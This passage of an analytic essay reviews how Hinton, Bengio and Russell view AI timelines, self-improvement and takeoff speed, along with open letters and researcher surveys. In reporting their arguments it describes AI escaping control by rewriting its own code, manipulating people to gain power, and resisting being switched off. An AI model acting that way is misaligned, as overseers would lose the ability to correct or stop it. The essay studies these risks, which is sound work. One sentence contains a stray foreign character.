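Hinton's argument also had a gap when he made it in 2023. Companies used weight sharing only to train their models, which was slow and needed vast amounts of data. They then froze the weights, so a chatbot kept nothing it learned from talking to customers. The quick learning that had impressed Hinton in GPT-4 took place within a single conversation and did not change the weights, so copies did not share it and it was lost when the conversation ended. An AI that could learn that quickly and share what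 it learned between copies would be much more formidable than GPT-4 was.

Pooling experience also does more to broaden a system's abilities than to deepen them. If none of a thousand copies can work out how to prove a theorem, averaging their weights may not help. By May 2026, Hinton had partly answered this by arguing that models can keep improving without much new data (Fortune, 2026). Game-playing systems had already done this by playing against themselves. A model that generates its own training data is closer to self-improvement than one that learns only from human writing, though it still does not redesign its learning method.

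### Hinton's timelines since 2023

In early 2024 Hinton came closer than usual to saying how fast AI would advance after it passed people. Analytics India Magazine quotes him giving a probability of 0.5 that AI will be smarter than people within 20 years, and saying that it will probably be much smarter within a hundred. The eighty-year gap fits a slow takeoff better than one lasting days, but a hundred years is only an outer limit, so AI could pass people in 2040 and be far beyond them by 2041 without contradicting him.

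It is also hard to reconcile with his other figure. If he thought AI would most likely pass human ability in 5 to 20 years, he should have put the chance of that happening within 20 years well above half.

In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that most experts expected human-level AI in five to twenty years. MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025), citing Forbes, reports that his own estimate was within a decade. In May 2026, he expected AI to outdo the best mathematicians within ten years and to reach Einstein's level within twenty, according to Fortune. On the American television programme *Firing Line* that November, he estimated that AI would become smarter than people in three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

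Hinton's May 2023 forecast of five to twenty years gives a range of 2028 to 2043. His November 2026 forecast of three to ten years gives a range of 2029 to 2036. The early end has moved back by only a year, but he has dropped the late end, where AI might not pass people until the 2040s.

Hinton also uses "superintelligence" in a weaker sense than many of the people he is compared with. In a Guardian interview in the autumn of 2026, quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he said that it "means smarter than people", while Bostrom used it to mean something far beyond people. When Hinton talks about superintelligence in a few years, he is giving a timeline for AI smarter than people, which a reader with Bostrom's definition in mind could easily mistake for a prediction of a very fast takeoff.

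### Hinton on AI that improves itself

Self-improvement did come up in 2023, but mainly as a way for AI to escape control. That October, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Hinton warned that AI systems might escape human control by writing code to modify themselves. Fortune (2023) reported him saying he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety. The worry was that an AI that could change its own code might remove the restraints people had built into it, which could happen quickly or slowly.

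His other explanations of the danger that year didn't depend on speed either. MIT Sloan quotes him arguing that an AI with almost any goal would realise that more control would help it achieve that goal. An AI much smarter than people, having read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", could get that control by manipulating them. This argument would apply equally to an AI that had taken thirty years to become that clever.

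By September 2026, Hinton was saying that AI had begun to improve itself. He briefed members of Congress at a closed meeting in the Capitol on the 16th, and Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reported that as he left he warned that lawmakers had perhaps a year to set limits. "AI has now reached the point where AI is designing better AI," he told reporters, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, which draws on NBC News. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it would get out of control unless people did something.

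Asked that day how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". Separately, he said predictions of superintelligence had come down from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and then to "only a few years", a prediction he attributed to "a lot of the researchers". Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish report of the same remarks, combines the two statements in one quotation, which makes him seem to predict superintelligence within about a year.

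The time left to act can easily be shorter than the time left before superintelligence. If superintelligence were three years away and a new law took two years to pass and enforce, Congress would have one year to begin. A one-year deadline for politicians is therefore compatible with Hinton's usual timeline, and it isn't evidence of how fast AI will improve after it passes people.

Hinton's claim that AI is designing better AI is true in Ord's broad sense, which includes a little AI help with human research, but it does not mean that an intelligence explosion has started. Less than two weeks later, Hinton put his name to the paper by Chan and colleagues, who consider an explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

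On 3 October Hinton returned to the subject on X. 董 paraphrases his post in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Hinton wrote that the idea of recursive self-improvement causing an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. The post describes what other researchers believe, and in this account Hinton does not say when the explosion would happen or how long it would last. But he now treats Good's idea as a real possibility for the near future and asks people to take it seriously, which is a clear departure from the reasons he gave in 2023.

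He was not entirely consistent about how far AI had come in improving itself. In September he said that AI was already designing better AI. On *Firing Line* in November, according to Amar Ujala, he said that AI still does what people teach it, but that systems able to write their own code and make themselves smarter would come soon. He most likely meant partial help in September and something close to full automation in November, but he did not make the distinction.

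Later that month Hinton gave his shortest timeline, which he took from Christiano. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reports that, before speaking to European Union leaders in Dublin on 13 November, Hinton said he had been telling people AI might get smarter than them within ten years. Then he heard Christiano's lectures, which he summed up as "This stuff might happen in the next 18 months" and found terrifying. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) also distinguishes Christiano's estimate, which Hinton repeated because it alarmed him, from Hinton's own, which was still three to ten years around that time.

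Even a longstanding gradualist, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano, can think that very little time is left. Christiano also belongs to the movement whose conclusions Hinton is supposed to have reached independently. Hinton's remarks in May 2023 are some evidence of what a neural-network researcher concluded from the systems themselves, but by November 2026 he was partly relying on what Christiano had told him.

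### Bengio's case in 2023

Bengio changed his estimate at about the same time. Fortune noted that May that his public concern had for years been more immediate problems. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed his mind. In an August 2023 blog post on the psychology of AI researchers facing catastrophic risk, he estimated that it was 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

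This is the range Hinton had given in May, though with much less confidence. The two are old colleagues who had seen the same systems and talked to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be. In July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI could come within a few years or decades, and that five years was the really worrying possibility because it would leave too little time to prepare.

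In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible because the brain is a biological machine. Once people understand the principles well enough to build one, he argues, it should surpass human level because computers have advantages that brains lack. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals. Such an AI could be dangerous to everyone unless its goals included the well-being of humanity.

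The advantages Bengio lists are nearly the same as Hinton's. An AI can copy itself onto other computers and combine what all the copies learn, which he noted was already a standard way of training large networks. It can also read the whole internet, because computers take in information much faster than people do. He wrote that pooled experience would increase the rate at which AI could become more intelligent compared with people. His claim about speed rests on copying and bandwidth and doesn't involve an AI designing a better AI.

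The first premise is the least controversial. The argument is weakest at the second, which assumes that a computer able to learn as well as a person would also have a computer's usual advantages. Such a system might need so much hardware that its owner could afford only a few copies, which would limit the benefit of sharing what they learn for a while. But the number of copies would grow as hardware got cheaper, so this is a reason to expect a delay, not to think that AI will stop at the human level.

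### Bengio on AI research and the range of possible futures

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio argued that nobody can rule out AGI arriving much sooner than the many decades some sceptics expect. Laws and treaties take years to agree, so governments should prepare for a short wait as well as a long one. He also saw no reason to regard human intelligence as a maximum at which AI would stop. AI already does better than people at many particular tasks, and it has more memory and faster communication.

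Bengio does not commit in either reply to how fast AI will advance after it reaches human level. But in 2024 he also began to stress that AI might learn to do AI research. In an essay that October on AGI and international security, he argued that an AI as good as the best AI researchers could be run in very many copies, which would enormously enlarge the research workforce and speed up further advances. Davidson's model uses much the same mechanism. Bengio published this argument for rapid acceleration about two years before he signed the paper by Chan and colleagues.

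He concluded that the acceleration was possible enough to plan for, but did not say that it had to happen or how long it would last. The copies might spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments on. His claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's, which is that a system able to improve itself should either peter out or explode.

In February 2025 Bengio and his co-authors published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, his largest technical statement on the subject. They argued that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with agency, meaning the ability to plan and act in pursuit of goals. They proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

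Scientist AI, the remedy the paper proposes, could help human researchers make faster scientific progress, including on AI safety. It could also check the actions that AI agents propose and block dangerous ones. So Bengio isn't against AI that speeds up research, provided that the AI has no plans of its own. This suggests that he doesn't see speed alone as the main danger.

Bengio's timelines stayed fairly steady. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing in March 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, says that Bengio and Hinton both expected superintelligence "in as little as five years", which is the near end of a range rather than a central estimate. In October 2025 Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that major risks could be five to ten years away, and that people should prepare in case they came earlier. He was forecasting danger rather than human-level AI, though he sees the two as close together.

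The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, covers the widest range of futures of any forecast Bengio has put his name to. Progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, perhaps because developers run short of data or electricity. It could continue at about its current rate, in which case AI would be able to complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. Or it could accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. The January 2025 edition was just as open, with experts variously expecting slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances.

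Bengio chaired the report, but more than a hundred experts contributed to it, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty countries and several international bodies. Contributors who disagree with one another will produce a wide range whatever their chairman thinks, so it would be a mistake to quote the middle of it as Bengio's forecast. The range is compatible with his own 2023 estimate of five to twenty years, which runs from 2028 to 2043, so progress could stall until 2030 without proving him wrong.

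There is already some evidence that AI is advancing faster than the report's middle path. According to 董, OpenAI was reporting by September 2026 that its internal systems could often complete research tasks that take its staff several days. OpenAI was describing its own systems, and tasks it selects itself may be easier than they sound. But if the claim is roughly right, one company's systems had begun to reach a level of ability that the report associated with steady progress to 2030, within months of the report's publication.

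Bengio had been writing about automated AI research since 2024, so signing the September paper, the subject of Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), was a smaller step for him than for Hinton. Before 2026, both men had also warned about AI that copies and improves itself, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists them among the prominent researchers who had done so. Forecasts that such AI will arrive soon, as distinct from warnings that it would be dangerous, became much more prominent in Hinton's statements in 2026.

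### Was either of them a gradualist?

Before 2023, Hinton thought AI was 30 to 50 years from passing people, and Bengio thought it was decades or centuries away. Those estimates are about when AI would pass people, and as Byrnes shows, a person can expect a wait of many years and then a very sharp takeoff. Writers who contrast Hinton and Bengio with Yudkowsky sometimes say that they expected gradual growth, which is misleading as a description of their views before 2023.

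Calling Hinton a gradualist is most defensible for 2023 to 2025. His main argument in those years was that copies of an AI can pool what they learn, which could让 AI surpass people without any runaway feedback. His remark about the next hundred years also allowed for slow progress afterwards. But he never argued, as Christiano did, that progress would have to be smooth. The label no longer fitted by September 2026, when he was telling reporters that recursive self-improvement had begun and signing a warning about an intelligence explosion.

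The case Bengio published in May 2023 relied, like Hinton's, on the ability of AI systems to be copied and to share information at high bandwidth, but by the autumn of 2024 he was arguing that automated researchers could speed up AI progress sharply. From 2023 to 2025, both men expected AI to surpass human ability, probably within about twenty years, but neither committed to a view of how fast it would improve after that.

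## Russell on breakthroughs, self-improvement and preparing early

Stuart Russell began to worry about superhuman AI about ten years before Hinton and Bengio did, although he expected it to take longer to arrive than most of his colleagues did. The first edition of the standard AI textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that in 2010 most people who took the danger seriously were from outside AI research. By 2013, years before ChatGPT, he thought this might be the most important question facing humanity.

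### A machine with the wrong objective

Russell starts his argument with what he calls the standard model. Engineers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives, so they give it an objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out the model's drawback in 1960, after watching a computer program learn to play draughts better than the man who wrote it. He argued that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

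The difficulty is that a written objective leaves out most of what people care about. Russell put this mathematically in a 2014 essay, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes. If the world has *n* variables and the objective mentions only some of them, the machine will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose a machine controls 100 units of water, and can send an amount *x* to the fields and leave an amount *r* in the river:

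maximise the harvest from *x*, where *x* + *r* = 100

If more water always means a bigger harvest and nobody mentioned the river, the best answer is *x* = 100 and *r* = 0. A weak machine might fail to find this answer or carry it out, but a very capable one would dry up the river. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable machine will try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

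This argument applies however long the machine took to build. In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell wrote that the standard model would become "progressively untenable" in real-world use, which suggests that the danger grows as AI becomes more capable.

Speed does affect whether people can correct the mistake. If the machine improves slowly, farmers may notice the river falling and rewrite the objective. But Russell argues that a capable enough machine will resist, since it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. Slow progress therefore helps only if people fix the objective before the machine can stop them. He doubts that they will, and cites social media as a warning. Companies set fairly simple algorithms to maximise clicks, and in his account the algorithms learned to make users more predictable by changing what they liked. Studies of how much these systems change people's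 politics have had mixed results, so the example illustrates his point but doesn't prove it.

Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence of their preferences. The Future of Life Institute reports that Open Philanthropy gave more than $5.5 million for a research centre at Berkeley where he could work on the problem. The grant came in 2016, three years after he became convinced of the danger, so it can't explain why he changed his mind.

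### Where an intelligence explosion fits

Russell has long known Good's argument, and slides from one of his talks, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, quote it. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that *if* an explosion began before people had learned to control machines only slightly smarter than themselves, there would be no time left to solve the problem and "the game would be over". Robin Hanson quotes this passage in *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review on Overcoming Bias.

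An explosion would make the danger worse by leaving no time for corrections, but the danger comes from the wrong objective. If diminishing returns brought self-improvement to a stop, the machine would still have the wrong objective. Even if it stalled below human level, human researchers could go on improving it. Yudkowsky also argued that the outcome depends on the machine's goals, but he forecast an explosion, while Russell's argument doesn't require one.

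### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell also warns that a scientific breakthrough could bring AI suddenly, even if machines don't improve themselves. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the atom was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in the *Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

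Yudkowsky used a chain reaction to illustrate how quickly AI might grow once it could improve itself. Russell is interested in how quickly somebody thought of the chain reaction. If only one such idea is missing, Russell argues, superintelligent AI "in some form could arrive quite suddenly". Byrnes forecasts this kind of jump, while Russell presents it only as a possibility.

"Essentially solved" overstates Szilard's progress, however, because he didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin didn't discover that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. Fermi's reactor ran in 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea, and the first bomb exploded in 1945, twelve years after it. The delay could be much shorter in AI, because a new learning method might run on computers that companies already own, but they would probably still need months to train a large model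 with it.

The story is also a single, famous case. It shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens, and experts have been right to dismiss plenty of other ideas. It is a good reason not to rely on a long wait for a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that a short wait is likely.

Russell was himself "fairly confident" in 2019 that there was some breathing space, because he thought superintelligence needed several major breakthroughs. A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose the average wait for superintelligence is twenty years. If it needs one breakthrough that could come at any moment, the chance of getting it within five years is

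1 − e^(−5/20) ≈ 22%

If it needs four breakthroughs in a row, each with an average wait of five years, the average total wait is still 20 years, but the chance of it arriving within five years falls to about 2%. Once researchers have made three of the breakthroughs, the chance of the last one arriving within five years is 63%. The time left to prepare shrinks as research succeeds, and people may not know how many breakthroughs remain.

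One of the breakthroughs Russell listed was getting machines to understand language and use common sense. He gave the example of a test question for ten-year-olds about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is best for a roller-skate race. To answer it, a machine has to know that the skates are on people's feet. He thought that AI's leading experts would fail to build human-level AI from existing ideas even with unlimited resources, and that faster machines alone would "give you the wrong answer more quickly".

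Language models now answer questions like this easily, largely because they were trained with more data and computing power. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from late 2026, Russell says that the latest edition of his textbook with Norvig, put together in 2019, already explained how to build these networks and train them on huge amounts of text. It also included samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He says nobody at the time expected what such a model wrote to be true. His experience supports his view that progress is hard to predict, but it also counts against his confidence in 2019 that more computing power wouldn't achieve much without new ideas.

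### The message from the aliens

Russell usually refuses to say when superintelligent AI will arrive. He notes that earlier forecasters have been embarrassingly wrong, including the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. He also believes the answer depends on breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. He did answer once, at a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015. According to Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, he said "strictly off the record" that it might come within his children's lifetime. A newspaper published the remark less than two hours later. In *Human Compatible* he puts his timeline at "say, eighty years", when most active researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century.

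Russell also avoids giving a date because there may be no single moment when superintelligence arrives. Machines already beat people at some tasks, and he expects them to become superhuman at others, such as biomedical research and running companies, well before they can do everything. These "partially superintelligent" systems would raise many of the same problems as a fully general one. Russell considers both this gradual progress and the jump that his Szilard story allows for possible, and he does not choose between them.

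Russell's best-known argument for preparing early comes from a talk he gave in November 2013 to a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced that it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. He said this would cause pandemonium, yet people had hardly reacted to the prospect of superintelligent AI. TIME retells his later version, an email exchange in which the aliens announce their arrival and humanity sends an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it gets back.

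So a long timeline is not in itself a reason to wait. Russell illustrates this with an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, fifty years after his book came out. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to deal with it. The right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as when the danger arrives. If the work takes forty years, it has to begin by 2029, but if it takes five, it can wait until 2064. With AI, people don't know when the danger will arrive or how long the preparations will take, so starting late risks not being ready in time.

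The comparison with aliens is misleading about how AI might develop. The aliens would arrive all at once, already superior to people, whereas people are building AI themselves and can study weaker versions first. Another difference, which Russell points out, is that people have some say over AI.

Hanson thinks the comparison with an asteroid fails too, because astronomers would know what was coming. In his Overcoming Bias review, he compares Russell's warning to telling people in 1500 that nuclear weapons might be possible, when they could have done little with the information except save money and wait to learn more. He also objects that Russell is asking a lot of AI researchers by wanting them to stop building machines with simple fixed objectives and start again on a different basis.

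Hanson had a point about early designs. Russell was mainly concerned with machines that people give an explicit objective. Today's chatbots get most of their abilities from learning to predict text, and it is much less clear what objective, if any, they end up with. But some preparation, such as training specialists and setting up regulators, doesn't depend on the design. Hanson's advice to wait also assumed that, about ten years before the danger arrived, people would know much more. We are already within that decade if AI becomes smarter than people in the three to ten years Hinton estimated in November 2026.

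### Russell in 2025 and 2026

Russell has sounded more urgent lately without adopting the short timelines of the AI companies. According to Infobae's *Estamos jugando a la ruleta rusa* (2025), a report on a podcast interview, he told the host that leading technology executives expected AGI between 2026 and 2035. He also wondered whether humanity had already crossed a kind of event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing escapes. He was describing the pull of money, which gets harder to resist as AGI gets closer, rather than a runaway machine. He said he would press a button to pause AI progress for fifty years if one existed.

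In February 2026 Russell still doubted that more data and computing power would take language models to human-level intelligence. "I’ve never really bought into this scaling argument," he said in Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. He argued that the industry was already seeing diminishing returns from making models bigger, and that the bubble would burst without major breakthroughs that nobody can predict. These diminishing returns are different from the diminishing returns to research that could stop an intelligence explosion. A company could gain little from a bigger model and still make rapid progress if AI systems were finding better methods.

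AI has kept improving quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks that take seconds. This makes it hard to believe that progress has stalled. But they also note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models learning from whether their own attempts succeed, which Russell could fairly call a new idea rather than more of the same. He now accepts that the systems can do a great deal, and said in late 2026, in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, that they were already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors.

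His account of the danger has changed less. At a summit in New Delhi that February, he again traced the problem to "a combination of misalignment and competence", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He also argued that training language models on vast amounts of text is itself unsafe, and that companies can't fix this by adding safety measures afterwards.

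He also doesn't think slower progress would be enough. In 2019 he compared AI researchers who denied that they would succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff with all of humanity on board and promises to run out of fuel first. In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, the interviewer asked him about a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow down AI development. Russell said that slowing down on its own was like approaching the cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that a company could pass only by showing its system was safe, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers, and he thought Amodei was really asking for the same thing.

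Governments may not put up such a barrier in time. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* (2026), Gilman recounts Russell saying that the head of an AI company had told him governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered this the best case, since the alternative was a larger, irreversible disaster. Waiting for a disaster before acting works only if the first one is survivable, and after a sudden jump in AI ability it might not be.

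Russell did not co-write the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which has 22 authors. His absence does not show whether he agrees with it. The paper cites two works that he co-wrote, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

When NDTV asked in late 2026 whether people would lose control gradually or suddenly, Russell said it could be either. In the gradual case, people hand over more and more of their work to machines, lose the ability to do it themselves and come to depend on them. In the sudden case, powerful machines decide that people are a threat and kill them, perhaps by removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Such machines would have to be far more capable than people, but even if they took thirty years to become that capable, they could carry out the attack in a day.

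## What academic signatories and surveyed researchers expect

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are eminent, but they are only three people. The claim that scientists in general share the rationalists' fears usually rests on open letters signed by many professors and on surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. A signature shows only that someone agreed with enough of a letter to sign it, so what the letter commits its signatories to matters more than how many people signed.

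### Speed in the joint statements

The Future of Life Institute organised the first well-known letter in January 2015. Its signatories agreed that "AI research is progressing steadily" and that AI systems must do what people want. Yudkowsky signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, who later became one of the best-known critics of warnings about extinction. They could both sign because the letter contains no date and no account of how AI would become dangerous. The accompanying research agenda mentioned the intelligence explosion, but only as something worth studying. It quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who doubted that one would happen but still wanted more work on making complex systems predictable.

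In March 2023 the same institute published the pause letter, which asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) counts more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Bengio and Russell signed, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" between companies and asked whether people should build minds that might eventually outsmart and replace them. The word "eventually" gives no timeline, and the letter doesn't mention AI that improves itself.

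The letter is about how quickly companies were building and releasing models that nobody understood. Many product launches in one year are poor evidence about takeoff speed. Yudkowsky refused to sign, writing in TIME that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in May 2023. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the center said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no timeline, and the comparison doesn't imply one, since governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come.

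The most specific of these documents is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. They noted that companies can copy AI systems by the million and that programmers already used AI to speed up work on AI. They concluded that people should take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas within this decade or the next (by about 2040).

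That is a loose timeline. Russell, who had put his own timeline at about eighty years in 2019, could sign without giving up that estimate, because signing meant taking the possibility seriously, not expecting it. The feedback the authors described, in which AI helps programmers work faster, is much weaker than an intelligence explosion. It is recursive self-improvement only in Ord's broad sense, and the authors did not forecast how far it would go.

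In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a statement listing red lines for AI. One of them rules out AI that makes copies of itself or upgrades itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and taken part in it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed the statement, as did Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. The signatories evidently thought self-improving AI was possible and dangerous, or they would have had little reason to forbid it. But the rule would apply equally to a system that took ten years to improve itself and one that took a weekend. The statement's only hint about timing is a warning that AI could threaten humanity "within our lifetimes".

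The superintelligence statement of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Its preamble says that companies have stated the goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. A signatory could doubt that they will succeed by then and still want to stop them from trying.

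| Document | Timeline | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | None, only "steady" progress | None in the letter; a topic for study in the research agenda |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | None |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | AI might outperform people in many critical areas by about 2040 | AI already helps to build AI; no forecast of an explosion |
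| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Danger "within our lifetimes" | A red line, whatever its speed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | The companies' own goal of the coming decade | None |

None of the six texts commits its signatories to expecting an intelligence explosion or a sudden jump. The vaguest texts have the most signatories, as expected, since each added claim gives some people a reason not to sign. Only 22 people put their names to the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, and the thousands who signed the earlier letters have not endorsed it.

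### Why experts signed the pause letter

People can also sign a letter for reasons that aren't in it. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. Of the 37 who replied, 21 were interviewed and the rest filled in a form. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads from five continents.

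Almost none of them signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Most wanted to get the attention of the public and regulators, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Some disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. A large majority did not expect the kind of apocalypse parts of the letter warn about.

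The signatories told Struckman and Kupiec they were worried about disinformation, phishing emails, lonely people becoming attached to chatbots, unemployment, autonomous weapons and the power of a few large companies. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, thought the field had forgotten ordinary engineering practice, such as testing a new kind of bridge before letting the public drive over it. Vardi wanted people to deal with present dangers first. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, adding that he was not saying whether it was coming.

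A few sounded more like the rationalists. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that people should not build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, said that engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Bostrom's argument for solving the control problem in advance rests on the same fear. But Rosman did not claim that AI would suddenly improve itself, and he applied the fear to companies that he thought were already releasing their products recklessly.

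Struckman and Kupiec wrote this small study for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed. Signatories who agreed to a half-hour interview with students may differ from those who did not answer the email. Struckman and Kupiec also often write "many" or "several" instead of giving counts, so readers can't tell from the interviews what share of signatories feared extinction.

Both forms asked whether AGI was likely within a lifetime, but neither asked what would happen after that, so the study doesn't show how many signatories expected an intelligence explosion. However, the interviewers asked open questions and recorded worries as minor as data centres' water use, and they did not list self-improvement among the dangers. If the idea had persuaded many of these people to sign, it would probably have come up.

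### What researchers in general expect after human-level AI

Signatories already thought something was wrong. Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed a broader group, researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The questions come from people close to the rationalists, although most of the respondents are outside that circle. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, also wrote the reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts was for years a project of MIRI.

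*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, which received 2,778 responses, 15% of the people contacted successfully. The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent got one of three questions about what would happen around or after that point. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording of all three.

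In one survey question, respondents rated how likely a modern version of Good's argument was to be "broadly correct". According to this version, if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", they will speed up progress in technology, including AI. "Over a short period (less than 5 years)", this feedback loop could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

In another question, which leaves out the argument, respondents estimated the chance that global technological improvement "will dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence, within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. In the last question, they estimated the chance, over the same two periods, of machines that are "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were as follows, with the number of respondents in brackets.

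| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Progress about ten times faster within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Progress about ten times faster within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
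| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Respondents' views of the intelligence explosion argument varied widely around the median. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% thought the argument more likely right than wrong, 21% gave it about an even chance and 50% thought it unlikely. In 2023 the figures were 29%, 24% and 47%. Only about a quarter of respondents in either year put its chance at 20% or less.

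The answers about the explosion and about faster progress fit together better than one might expect from different groups of people. A 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years leaves an 80% chance that it hasn't happened. If the yearly chance stayed the same, the chance of a speed-up within five years would be

1 − 0.8^(5/2) ≈ 43%

That is within the 41–60% range that the typical respondent gave the explosion argument, which also has a five-year limit. The same calculation gives about 97% for thirty years, well above the 80% that respondents chose. Many seem to think that if the speed-up doesn't come fairly soon, something may be preventing it. The comparison is rough because the explosion question is about what *could* happen if AI did nearly all research.

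The typical respondent expected a much slower transition to superintelligence than Yudkowsky does, giving it a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. If the yearly chance is constant in between, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 22 years, which Bostrom would call a slow takeoff. The question also sets a fairly low bar, since it counts machines that are either "vastly cheaper" than people or vastly more capable. An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), found much the same, as experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI.

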